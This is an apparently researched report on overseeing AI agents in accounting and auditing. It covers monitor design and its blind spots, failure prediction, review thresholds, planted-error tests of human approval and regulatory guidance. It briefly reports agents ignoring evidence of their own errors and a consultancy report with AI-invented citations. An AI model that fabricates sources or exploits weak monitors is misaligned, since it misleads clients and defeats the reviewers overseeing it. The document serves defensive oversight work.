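The setup nearly guaranteed the masking result, because the agent never reported an error and so its reports could not differ between clean and faulty documents. The monitors mostly measured properties such as completeness and timing, which would hardly change if one price or date were altered. They might have missed the planted errors even in a system with no broken connections. Testing this would require repairing the two faults and running the same bundles again. The researchers limit the masking claim to faults that affect every document in the same way. A fault that cuts off only long documents, for example, could leave errors in short ones detectable.

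The CV of 1.25 has a simple explanation too. If a monitor has either one finding or none in each run, and has one in a proportion p of runs, then:

CV = √((1 − p) / p)

If a monitor fires in 41% of runs, the coefficient of variation (CV) is 1.20 even when the findings are random. The observed CV differs slightly because some runs had two findings. The CV therefore depends on how often a monitor fires, not on whether it compares documents or runs. One within-run quality monitor had 61 findings in 59 of the 220 runs, for a CV of about 1.7. That is higher than the figure for the cross-run monitors, although Boston and colleagues describe low variation as typical of within-run monitoring.

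At least one of the two efficiency monitors could never have raised an alert, because its threshold was a z-score of 3.0 and no z-score among ten documents can exceed 2.85. Shiffler proved that the largest possible z-score in a set of n measurements is (n − 1)/√n. If an agent spends ten seconds on each of nine documents and an hour on the tenth, the slow document raises both the mean and the standard deviation, so its z-score is still only 2.85. The other efficiency monitor also used a threshold of 3.0 for some of its measurements.

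A firm that saw no alerts from these monitors might wrongly conclude that its agent was working efficiently. It could avoid this by comparing each document with a long history of similar ones, or by using Grubbs' test, which adjusts the threshold to the number of measurements. The threshold for ten documents is about 2.29 at the 5% significance level, using the formula published by the US standards institute NIST.

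Four of the five researchers work for Reins AI, which sells guidance on AI projects, according to Built In's *Reins AI*. The company could benefit from the conclusion that firms should start monitoring early. But the researchers published their failed hypothesis and the footnote about hidden files, and readers can work out most of the problems above from the reported numbers.

### What a firm can still use

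The advice to fix broken connections first is sound even without the masking result, because if an agent reads every document as an invoice, its error rate mostly measures that fault. Before any statistical monitoring, a firm can check for this by sending a few documents of each type through the system and confirming that every part receives the input it needs. Planted errors would have been an even more direct test here, since the agent missed all 100 and a reviewer could have seen after the first few that something was badly wrong.

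It also helps to separate repeated faults from variable ones. If the firm had grouped identical findings, the 10,057 about unsupported values would have become one item and the 220 about missing documents another, leaving 176 other findings to sort. A person could have opened one example from each group and discovered the invoice template and the hidden files.

Ranking by consequence is useful if the firm ranks each finding, not just the monitor that produced it. A missing contract that supports a £3 million expense matters more than a missing duplicate of a delivery note. The number of affected documents also matters, because a fault that is minor in one file may be serious if it occurs in every file.

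Boston and colleagues also propose three stages of monitoring as a system matures:

- **Characterisation.** The firm finds out which parts and connections are broken.
- **Error detection.** Once it has repaired them, it looks for mistakes in the agent's work. Variation may now show where the agent catches an error on some runs but not others.
- **Reliability tracking.** When the system is mature, the firm records how often it fails, how long repairs take and whether they work.

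They predict that repairing the template fault would reduce that monitor's findings from 45.7 per run to nearly zero. The experiment covers only the first stage, and they present the other two as a hypothesis. A firm has no reason to wait for the second stage before asking experts to check some of the agent's work.

### Which signals predict failure

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) measures how well different signals separate failed runs from successful ones, using agents that handle airline and retail customers. It focuses on silent failures, in which the agent ends without an error message but has not completed the task. In the main test, a small, older model succeeded in only 64 of 660 runs.

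| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model's internal states | 0.79 |
| Number of steps | 0.72 |
| Repeated loops of steps | 0.67 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.64 |
| Text unlike that of successful runs | 0.55 |
| An AI grader's estimate that the run failed | 0.43 |

The most effective monitoring method compared the model's internal states, the numbers it computes before choosing its next step, with those from successful runs. But a firm that rents a model from a supplier usually can't see these numbers. The AI grader did no better than chance, and when asked for a plain verdict, it called 99% of the runs failures.

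Run length was a useful signal of failure only in the airline setting, where failed runs tended to be longer than successful ones. Failed retail runs were slightly shorter. An audit firm would therefore need to set separate length limits for cash, revenue and other workpapers. On a set of questions about financial reports, monitoring one model through its internal states scored 0.76, compared with 0.67 for monitoring through text, but the researchers consider this comparison exploratory.

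Even the best signal produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Naagarajan and Streif set their monitor so that it wrongly flags 10% of successful runs. If 5% of all runs fail, only a quarter of its alerts are correct, and if 1% fail, only 6% are. In 1,000 runs with ten failures, it would flag about six of the failures and 99 successful runs. They recommend using the scores to decide which runs people review first.

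A failure predictor's high score may also reflect the difficulty of the tasks more than anything that went wrong in a run. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks. An agent solved the first task in nine of ten attempts and the second in one of ten. A predictor that uses only these success rates has an AUROC of 0.90 across the 20 runs. But it gives every attempt at the same task the same score, so it can't identify which attempts will fail.

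The same pattern appeared in a much larger set of about 80,000 runs. A predictor based only on past failure rates scored 0.945 overall but exactly 0.50, or chance, when comparing attempts at the same task. Monitors that watched the first few steps of a run scored only 0.50 to 0.55 on that comparison. In one simulation, stopping doubtful runs early became worthwhile only at scores of about 0.84 to 0.93. The signals grew stronger later in a run but were weaker for more capable models.

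Most of these tasks involved programming, so the exact figures may not apply to accounting, but the distinction between identifying difficult tasks and identifying wrong attempts does. A firm can use a score that tracks difficulty to decide which tasks to give to its staff, but not to tell which of two attempts at the same cutoff test is wrong. A firm considering a monitor should ask for its results on repeated attempts at the same task.

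How a study defines failure also affects what its accuracy figures mean. In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on the logs of a stock market assistant. One detector reached 98% accuracy, and another that learned only from normal runs reached 96%. But the researchers labelled a run abnormal if it contained an error message, departed from a path chosen by an expert or used any tool more than once. They did not check whether the answer was right. An agent that called a calculator twice to confirm a total would count as abnormal.

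The detectors relied heavily on measures such as the number of steps and tools, so they easily found loops and errors. The few abnormal runs they missed mostly followed short paths that differed only subtly from the expected one. An accounting agent that opens one wrong document and then finishes normally would probably look much like these missed runs.

Some logs contain direct evidence of a mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined runs in which an error led to a visible problem. In 72% of them, the log held evidence of the error before the problem appeared. The agents acted on that evidence in only 7 of these 68 runs. In 19 others, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on.

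A firm could look for this pattern in its own logs, for instance by flagging any payment the agent recommends when a purchase order lacks approval. Another warning sign is an agent reaching a conclusion immediately after a failed search. *Taxi* (2026), a study of agents that assess reported problems in software, found this in 4–14% of verdicts. It also found that most of the least typical runs ended in a correct decision, so unusual runs are worth reviewing, though they are weak evidence of an error.

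### Inputs unlike those tested

A monitor can also check the documents before the agent starts. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) proposes two layers of monitoring. The first detects unfamiliar kinds of input, with a separate detector for each data source. An alert activates the second layer, which shows a person how the agent is handling the input, for example through its written reasoning. The person can let the agent continue, interrupt it or switch to a safer procedure.

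They give the example of an agent that watches for leaks while a ship takes on hydrogen fuel. A pressure reading unlike any in the training data triggers an alert. The operator sees from the agent's reasoning that it has recognised a possible leak and acted cautiously, so there is no need to intervene. In a finance department, the first invoice in Japanese yen might trigger an alert, and an accountant would check which exchange rate the agent had used and why.

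The second layer is necessary because unfamiliar inputs are often harmless. A familiar supplier may redesign its invoice without changing what any of the fields mean, and a good agent should handle the new layout. A change in the right treatment is more serious, for example when the supplier starts leasing equipment to the company instead of selling it. Flehmig and colleagues note that many detectors react more strongly to the harmless kind of change, which causes false alarms.

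The explanation shown to the person may also be misleading, because a model's written reasoning can sound plausible without reflecting how it reached its answer. The proposal assumes that the firm tested the system perfectly before deployment and that its software connections work, which was not true of the agent in Boston and colleagues' experiment. Flehmig and colleagues have not tested the framework in practice, and they say it suits only decisions that leave time for a person to think.

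Some evidence for the first layer comes from other fields. A detector can convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measure how far that list is from the lists for familiar texts. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that a simple version based on the angle between the lists is highly effective. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested monitors for behaviour such as deception. A small monitor combined with a detector for unfamiliar inputs did better than a monitor 20 times as large.

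It is hard to say which inputs are unfamiliar to a language model, however, because, as *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) points out, these models learn from such a broad range of web text. A firm can draw a clearer line by comparing new documents with those it used to test its agent. If the tests covered invoices of up to ten pages in pounds and euros, a 40-page invoice in dollars is outside the tested range, even if the model saw thousands of similar ones in training.

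### When an agent is consistently wrong

A firm can also run the same task several times and treat disagreement as a warning. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times each on 200 questions that required facts from several documents. Disagreement between runs predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.78. For three of the models, accepting an answer only when three runs agreed raised accuracy from 74–82% to 87–88%, but it left about 40–45% of the questions unanswered and tripled the cost per question.

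Taking the majority answer instead of requiring agreement improved accuracy by at most two points, because the agents often repeated their mistakes. Even when all three runs of the fourth model, Gemini 3 Pro, agreed, their answer was right only 73% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most consistent and accurate of the four, but 61% of its errors came on questions where its runs took nearly the same path, compared with 25% for Llama 3.1 70B. As an agent becomes more consistent, disagreement between its runs may therefore reveal a smaller share of its remaining errors.

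*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found the same problem with difficult multiple-choice science questions. The study collected answers from each model in sets of 50. In 77% of GPT-4.1's sets, at least 80% of the answers were the same, and in 48% of those sets the shared answer was wrong. GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate. These are older models and unusually hard questions, so the error rate won't carry over to accounting, but the result shows that agreement can be weak evidence that an answer is correct.

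Using a second model to check an agent may not help much, since models from different companies can share mistakes. Ding found that some smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. In *Taxi*, pairs of models that reached opposite verdicts had investigated the problem in almost the same way as pairs that agreed. The mistake was in the final judgement, so a monitor that watched only the agents' steps would have had little to detect.

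The agent's own confidence has a similar limit. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish calibration, which is how closely confidence matches accuracy, from discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. An agent that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a reviewer find the 10% of answers that are wrong. The researchers found that calibration had improved in recent models, while discrimination had improved on customer service tasks but not on general assistant tasks.

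The agent could record the January invoice for December maintenance in the wrong year and still pass every check in this section. If it always uses the invoice date to choose the accounting year, every run will give the same wrong answer. An expert who looks at when the contractor did the work can find the mistake.

Experts should therefore also check some runs that the monitor did not flag, because checking only the alerts can't show how many errors it missed. Suppose a monitor flags 100 of 1,000 runs, and experts find errors in 20 of them. They also check a random 60 of the other 900 and find errors in three, which suggests about 45 among all 900. The monitor has caught only 20 of an estimated 65 errors.

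## Deciding when a person takes over, and whether the review works

An agent may already have paid an invoice by the time an expert checks the finished run. A firm can instead have the agent pass doubtful cases to a person before acting on them. This prevents errors only if the agent passes on the right cases and the person notices what is wrong with them.

### How a confidence threshold works

Under the usual handoff rule, the agent acts if its confidence in an answer is above a threshold. Otherwise, a person takes over.

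Suppose an agent processes 1,000 invoices and gets 50 wrong. Its confidence score is 98% on 900 of them and 80% on the other 100, and the firm sends any invoice scored below 90% to a reviewer. The 100 invoices that go to reviewers contain 20 errors, and the reviewers catch 16. That leaves 34 errors in the books, including four that reviewers missed and 30 in invoices that nobody reviewed.

To measure calibration, or how closely confidence matches accuracy, Rabanser and colleagues sort answers into bands by confidence and calculate:

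calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in a band and N is the total number of answers. The agent got 96.7% of the first 900 invoices right and 80% of the other 100, so its confidence was 1.3 percentage points too high in the first band and matched its accuracy in the second. Its calibration score is about 0.99 out of 1.

The agent is almost perfectly calibrated but much worse at discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC is only 0.66, and 30 of its 50 errors have confidence scores above the threshold.

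The table shows what happens to the errors if the firm still hands over 100 invoices but the agent's discrimination or the reviewers' success rate changes.

| | Errors handed over | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence no better than chance | 5 | 4 | 46 |
| The example above | 20 | 16 | 34 |
| Same agent, reviewers catch everything | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Better discrimination, reviewers catch 80% | 40 | 32 | 18 |

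Perfect reviewers would remove only four more errors, while better discrimination (confidence scores that better separate right answers from wrong ones) would remove 16. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. If an agent states 60% confidence on every right answer and 55% on every wrong one, it is very badly calibrated, but a threshold of 58% still sends every error to review.

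### Setting the threshold by cost

Calibration matters when the firm uses confidence to work out whether a review is worth its cost. If c is the agent's confidence, d the share of errors that reviewers catch, L the loss from an error and r the cost of a review, the firm should hand over a case when:

(1 − c) × d × L > r

If a review costs £10, an uncaught error costs £500 and reviewers catch 80% of errors, the firm should have a person review every invoice on which the agent's confidence is below 97.5%. The 900 invoices on which the agent stated 98% confidence would therefore go unreviewed. But its true accuracy on them was 96.7%, so each review would have prevented an expected loss of about £13, more than the £10 it cost. Overconfidence of just 1.3 percentage points would have led the firm to skip reviews that were worth doing.

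The same formula shows why some cases should go to a person however confident the agent is. If an error would cost £200,000, a £10 review is worthwhile unless the chance of error is below about 1 in 16,000. By the 3/n rule, the firm would need about 48,000 checks without an error to establish a rate that low. Sending every large payment and every change of bank details to a person is more practical.

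Fixed rules like these also help when the agent doesn't recognise that it should stop, since Huang and colleagues found that agents tended not to leave items open.

### Whether agents know when they are wrong

Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after it finished a task. Recent models, especially Claude models, were better calibrated. But their discrimination, or how well their confidence ratings separated successes from failures, had generally improved only on τ-bench's customer service tasks. On GAIA's general assistant tasks, discrimination was worse in some of the newest models.

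A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise better-calibrated confidence even if the agent were no better at identifying its own mistakes. Calibration and discrimination were also modestly worse on GAIA's harder tasks, though this varied by model. The study did not cover accounting, so a firm has to measure discrimination on its own work, preferably with separate results for routine and complex tasks.

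How much an agent's unreliability matters depends on how its answer is used. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts alone.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A firm can also choose the threshold from past cases with known answers. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses those cases to set a threshold that limits the expected error rate on new ones, even if the agent's confidence isn't calibrated.

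For invoices, the firm takes n past cases that experts have checked. For each possible threshold t, it counts k(t), the number of invoices that the agent would have kept and got wrong. It then chooses the lowest threshold for which:

(k(t) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here α is the largest acceptable share of invoices that the agent keeps and gets wrong. The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next invoice as a possible error, which protects the firm against a sample that happens to contain unusually few errors.

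In the example, the agent kept 30 wrong invoices out of 1,000, so the left side is 31/1,001, or 3.1%. The threshold would satisfy a limit of 4% but not one of 3%. For a limit of 1%, the agent could keep at most nine of the 50 wrong invoices. If its confidence were no better than chance, the firm would have to hand over about 82% of all invoices to meet that limit. The method can guarantee a low error rate even for an agent with poor discrimination, but people then have to handle most of the invoices.

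The guarantee is an average over many possible samples and new cases, so the rate in a particular month can be higher. It also covers only the agent's decisions, so the four errors that reviewers missed are in addition to the 30.

The same method can limit financial losses if the firm sets a maximum loss per invoice. That maximum replaces the 1 in the numerator. With a maximum of £200,000 and 1,000 past invoices, this adds about £200 per invoice to the estimated loss, even if the firm finds no errors in those invoices. To control rare, expensive mistakes, the firm therefore needs either a very large sample or a rule that sends all such cases to a person.

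The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same mix as the past ones. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 past invoices were routine and 100 complex, and each group contained 15 of the 30 errors that the agent kept. If complex invoices rise from 10% to 20% of the work, the agent will keep errors on about 4.3% of all invoices, which exceeds the 4% limit even though the agent has not changed. An update to the model or a new group of suppliers can also push errors above the limit.

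Setting a separate threshold for each stratum avoids the problem when only the mix of strata changes, but each stratum then needs its own checked cases. With a 4% limit, each needs at least 24. With fewer, the formula can't meet the limit even if none of the checked cases is wrong, so the firm has to hand every case in that stratum to a person.

### Whether reviewers trust the agent too much

When a person takes over a case, the result depends on how carefully they review it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. Peters (2022), in *Auditor Automation Usage and Professional Skepticism*, found that auditors were less sceptical of work done by an automated tool than of the same work done by a member of the audit team. Putting auditors in a mindset of looking for counterarguments reduced the effect. Peters found no evidence that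 the lower vigilance carried over to their next task.

A newer experiment found a more limited effect. The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026) reports that Emma Wiles of Boston University and colleagues gave managers five documents containing errors and 20 minutes to review as many as they could. The registered plan, *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, specified human resources or finance documents with planted errors. One group of managers was told that an AI tool had produced the work, another that an "AI employee" had, and a third that a person had.

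Overall, whether managers heard about an AI employee or an AI tool made little difference to how closely they checked the work. But among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, those who heard about an AI employee caught 16% fewer errors than those who heard about an AI tool. They were also 44% more likely to pass the work on for further review, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone*. Wiles's explanation is that people feel responsible for a mistake in their spreadsheet but may blame a named colleague for a mistake in the colleague's work.

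The result for these companies is weaker evidence than the overall result, because it comes from only part of the sample and such companies may differ in other ways. Still, calling an agent a tool takes no effort. The extra referrals add to the next reviewer's workload, and they help only if that person looks more closely.

Part of the problem may be that reviewers did not do the work themselves. In a study by Li, Gold and colleagues, auditors worked with a data test that revealed a warning sign of fraud. Of those who had developed the test themselves, 54% said more work was needed and raised it with their boss or the company's management, compared with 26% of those who had inherited the test, according to North Carolina State University's summary on AlphaGalileo, *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*. The study did not involve AI, but an auditor who receives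 an agent's workpaper is in much the same position as those who inherited the test.

Prefilled documents have a similar effect. In an experiment with audit staff, *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors’ Risk Assessment Accuracy* replicated earlier findings that auditors assess risk less accurately when workpapers are already filled in with last year's information. An agent's draft gives the reviewer even more ready-made answers to accept.

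### Who should receive the doubtful cases

Reviewers are expected to take extra care with cases the agent is unsure about, but junior staff may not. In research by Choi and Xie, experienced accountants intervened more often when the software's confidence was low. Less experienced ones were more likely to accept its output even when the software had flagged it as uncertain, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. The researchers told CFO Dive that junior staff might also underuse good suggestions. A firm may therefore gain very little from handing the invoices its agent is least sure about to its newest clerk.

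Experienced auditors can make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. In experiments described by the Illinois CPA Society (2026), highly experienced auditors largely ranked advanced data analytics and IT among their weakest skills. In Moone's *Study* (2026), a self-affirmation exercise helped auditors use AI-supported advice. A firm should therefore count how often its reviewers change correct answers as well as how often they approve wrong ones.

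One way to measure both is to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the agent's. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) used this method with pathologists, who judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%. In 560 assessments with AI support, they switched to the AI's answer 67 times. They corrected an error in 29 of those cases and abandoned a right answer in 38, or about 7% of the 560 assessments. Time pressure did not change how often they abandoned a right answer, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

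Requiring this for every invoice would take too long. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) also warns that mandatory checks can become a formality or make people more attached to a mistaken first view. A firm could require it only for a sample of cases, or for judgements such as impairments.

The design of the approval screen can also affect whether reviewers correct errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if this took extra effort. If approving an invoice takes one click and rejecting it requires a written explanation, tired reviewers have a reason to approve.

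### Whether reviews get worse as volume grows

In *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, Baer and Schnall (2021) studied 26,501 decisions by 30 credit officers at a large bank in March 2016. The officers decided whether to ease loan terms for customers who had trouble paying, and each handled an average of 46 requests a day. They rejected about 60% of requests, so rejection was the default.

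After adjusting for the loan's risk and the individual officer, Baer and Schnall found that the approval rate fell around midday. For a typical request, it was 36.3% before 11 a.m. and about four percentage points lower between 1 and 2 p.m. It recovered in mid-afternoon and fell again after 5 p.m. They estimated that the bank would have collected $509,023 more from that month's cases if the officers had approved requests at the early-morning rate all day.

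The officers seem to have chosen the default more often when they were tired. The default for someone reviewing an agent's work is usually to approve it, so tired reviewers would let more errors through. But the study measured time of day, not the number of cases each officer had already decided, and its cost estimate depends on a model of which customers would have repaid.

*An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* reports a study of 386,924 forecasts by financial analysts, who became less accurate as they issued more forecasts in a day. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* did not find this effect among nurses on a Swedish medical advice line, where the work is hard and repetitive. Because the evidence is mixed, a firm can't take a safe number of reviews per day from this research and will have to test its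 own reviewers.

### Testing whether approval is real

An approval log doesn't show whether the reviewer checked the agent's work before approving it. Hsu and colleagues suggest looking at how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject the work. If the logs show that reviewers accept everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as one that acts without case-by-case approval, regardless of its settings.

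| Measure | Warning sign | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per approval | 100 invoices approved in 20 minutes, or 12 seconds each | The invoices may be simple, or a slow reviewer may have been away from the desk |
| Edit rate | Reviewers almost never change anything | The agent's work may be good |
| Rejection rate | No rejections even after the work becomes harder | Reviewers may correct errors without rejecting the case |
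| Planted errors caught | Reviewers approve many of them | Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones |

A firm needs to compare edit and rejection rates with the error rate it expects. In the example, 20 of the 100 invoices handed over were wrong, so reviewers who changed or rejected only two would be missing most of the errors. But if only 1% of an agent's cases were wrong, reviewers who approved 99% of all cases might be catching every error.

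Planted errors give the most direct evidence of whether review works. Hsu and colleagues propose occasionally inserting a materially wrong action into the reviewer's queue and using software to block it before it takes effect. If reviewers catch 16 of 20, the estimated catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. The firm can pool results over several months to narrow that range. It can also place some errors early in the queue and others late to test whether reviewers get worse as they go.

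Some changes make careful review more likely. The approval screen can show exactly what the action will affect, such as the supplier and bank account for a payment. Hsu and colleagues also suggest forcing reviewers to engage with a case when it triggers a specific hazard or regulatory rule, for instance by making them open the contract before approving.

### Deloitte Australia's invented references

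In October 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of a A$440,000 fee for a report to the Australian government, according to the Associated Press. The report was consulting work, not an audit of accounts, and examined a computer system that automatically penalizes welfare recipients.

Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher, noticed that Deloitte's published report cited academic works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte's corrected version removed the false citations and the quotation, and disclosed the use of a generative AI system. The government department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

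Checking whether a cited book exists takes minutes and requires no expert judgement, so the review failed here as well as the drafting. Software could have flagged references missing from library catalogues, leaving people to check whether the real ones supported the text. Auditors can review an agent's workpapers the same way, with software confirming that each cited invoice is in the file and a person judging whether it is adequate evidence.

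Other companies report similar lapses. In a survey by the financial reporting software company Workiva, 84% of executives were at least somewhat confident that AI's contributions to an annual report would be accurate if nobody checked them. Yet 26% said internal audits had found AI errors that reached the board or people outside the company, according to Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*. Workiva sells products for this market. The 26% is also a share of executives rather than of errors, so it doesn't show how often review fails.

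### When review uses up the time saved

The cases that agents hand over tend to be the slow ones. Canale (2026), in *The Last Human Gate*, gives a formula for the share of the original human hours that remains after automation. Leaving out any upkeep that the old process needed, it is:

share remaining = φη + (1 − φ)μ + r + b

Here φ is the share of the original hours spent on the cases now handed to a person, η is the ratio of the time those cases take now to the time they took before, and μ is the share of the old time that people still spend on the other cases. Corrections add r and system upkeep adds b, both as shares of the original hours.

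Suppose an agent handles 80% of cases and passes the other 20% to people. If each of those passed on used to take twice the average time, together they took 40% of the original hours. If they now take 50% longer because the reviewer has to work out what the agent did, they take 60%. The agent's cases used to take the other 60% of the hours, so if people still spend a quarter of the old time on them, that adds 15%. If corrections and upkeep add 15% more, the total is 90% of the original hours, and the agent saves 10%.

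Canale applied the formula to an invented organisation with the equivalent of 140 full-time reviewers. With the same cases handed over each time, the staff needed ranged from about 44 to 169, depending on assumptions about review, corrections and upkeep. These figures are illustrative, but they show that the share of cases an agent completes isn't enough to predict savings.

An agent's poor writing can cancel the time it saves in an audit. Suppose a workpaper takes staff ten hours to prepare and a senior auditor two hours to review. If an agent prepares it instead, the review takes four hours, and half of the workpapers need eight hours of corrections. The average workpaper then takes eight hours of staff time instead of twelve. But if the agent writes in fragments and buries its conclusions, problems Huang and colleagues observed, the review might take eight hours, and the firm would save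 no time.

Firms can reduce review by using ordinary software to check fixed rules. Canale had three AI models review invented company projects against written policies. The best model met every requirement in about 95% of reviews, while a conventional program given the same rules and structured facts did so in all 1,700. A program can also enforce an approval limit, which leaves reviewers more time for questions such as whether to record a repair in December or January.

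## What regulators ask for, and how to state a claim about one agent

A regulator may require an audit firm or bank to justify its reliance on an agent, even if the firm has tested the agent and arranged for people to review its work. British and US regulators published advice in 2026, but none of it sets a maximum error rate for agents. Each firm therefore has to decide what to claim about its agent and what evidence would support that claim.

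### Britain's guidance for auditors

In March 2026, the FRC, Britain's audit regulator, published its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* for the technical teams that build AI tools in audit firms. It covers three risks to audit quality.

One risk is deficient output. A tool may invent, omit or distort information, reason badly or contradict itself. Another risk is that auditors misuse correct output. For example, a tool might search a set of contracts for leases and summarise only those. An auditor who mistakes this for a summary of everything in the contracts may overlook a debt that the client should have recorded.

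The third risk is that the method may not meet auditing standards, even if the tool works and auditors use it as instructed. An AI tool may examine every transaction rather than the sample auditors would have tested, but provide weaker evidence about each one. A firm that treated this as equivalent to vouching every transaction would overestimate how much it had checked.

The guidance also warns that small errors can grow as the parts of a system pass work to each other. Suppose one part of an agent reads a factory's expected growth rate as 3% when the document gives 2.5%. Another part then uses the correct formula to value a cash flow that starts at £1 million a year and grows forever, dividing £1 million by the 8% discount rate minus the growth rate. The misreading raises the valuation from £18.2 million to £20 million.

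Combining parts can cause two other problems. Information can change meaning as it passes through several steps, even if each step works properly. For example, a summary of a summary may drop the condition attached to a refund. Parts can also fail to exchange information as intended. In Boston and colleagues' experiment, the document types never reached the part that needed them. The FRC suggests removing unnecessary steps, checking work early, fixing the format in which parts exchange information, and keeping a record of the original goal.

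### Testing and review without a single right answer

The FRC divides its remedies into four groups: system design, certification, staff training and rules, and human review. Firms can rely more on some and less on others. If a tool does well in tests and staff know how to use it, reviewers may not need to look as closely. But if auditors write their own instructions for the tool, central tests are a weaker guide to its performance, and more review may be needed.

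An imperfect tool can still improve an audit. Suppose auditors who test a sample of contracts have a 60% chance of finding a particular misstatement, while a tool that reads every contract has a 90% chance when it works. Even if the tool fails completely one time in ten, its overall chance is 81%. Under the guidance, this reasoning is acceptable if the firm has considered the risk to the audit as a whole.

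In the guidance, certification is a firm's internal approval of one tool for one use. A firm usually can't inspect the training data behind a supplier's language model, so testing the output matters more than for other software. The suggested tests cover expected and unusual cases, diverse clients, and known weaknesses such as overconfidence.

Where answers depend on judgement, the FRC expects many tests to be qualitative and recommends structured criteria to limit bias and inconsistency. Rubrics serve this purpose. The firm decides how many deficiencies to tolerate and how serious they can be. The guidance gives no pass rate, sample size or number of repeated runs, so two firms could follow it and approve tools of very different quality.

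Reviewers may also need to form their own view before accepting the tool's output. For example, an auditor reviewing an AI-generated list of a client's main risks might draw up a separate list and compare the two. This takes longer than reading the tool's list, but it can reveal a risk the tool left out.

The guidance includes two invented examples. In the first, a tool summarises a client's board minutes and cites the passage behind each point. The firm tests it on minutes from organisations of different sizes and industries. It does not require perfect accuracy, because the auditor must still read the minutes. If the auditor did not have to read them, the firm would tolerate fewer errors.

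The second tool chooses which revenue contracts auditors should test. It extracts clear warning signs, such as refund terms, and assesses less clear ones, such as whether the client's promises in the contract count as separate obligations. It then calculates a risk score for each contract, and auditors test every contract that scores above a threshold. Accounting specialists set the threshold and how much each warning sign counts toward the score. During certification, the firm includes deliberately ambiguous contracts to check whether the tool refers them to a person.

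Nobody reviews the score of each contract in this example, so the FRC treats the tool's results in testing as a good guide to its performance in use. That is reasonable only if the client's contracts resemble the ones in the tests. Suppose 50 of a client's contracts are risky. A tool that found 90% of risky contracts in testing might find only 60% in an unfamiliar industry, and would then miss 20 instead of five.

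The auditors in the example watch for signs of such a problem while they test the selected contracts. They could get more direct evidence by also testing a random sample of the contracts the tool did not select. The example does not include this step, but the FRC does not present its examples as complete.

A firm may recertify a tool after an important update, a change of use, a problem in practice or a revision to auditing standards, or after a set period. It can also try a tool with a few teams before full certification. According to the guidance, these teams often carry out the ordinary audit procedure in parallel, so the firm can compare the tool's output with the results.

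### What US banking agencies left out

For fifteen years, US banks managed the risk of faulty or misused models under guidance called SR 11-7. In April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance covers traditional statistical models and AI, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The footnote adds that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything outside the guidance.

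SR 26-2 might therefore cover a bank's credit-scoring model but not the agent that uses the score in a credit memo. The practical difference is limited because the guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers. Supervisors can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or violations of the law. The exclusion mainly leaves banks without a common standard for judging whether their controls on agents are adequate.

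Banks can still apply some of the guidance to agents. It recommends "effective challenge", in which experts with enough independence and authority question a model and get it changed. It also recommends comparing a model's output with real outcomes. A bank can do this with an agent's default forecasts once enough loans have been repaid or defaulted, but it has no comparable test for the arguments in a credit memo.

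Supporters of the exclusion see it as useful flexibility. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that rigidly applying the old framework to language models was slowing thoughtful deployment. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools they can use. Detailed rules might also have gone out of date within months.

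The same American Banker article supports removing a framework that did not fit but considers the lack of a replacement risky, because examiners will still ask how a bank tests and monitors its agents. The bank may not learn which answers are good enough until the examination. Examiners were already asking about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, attorneys general urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies, as Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

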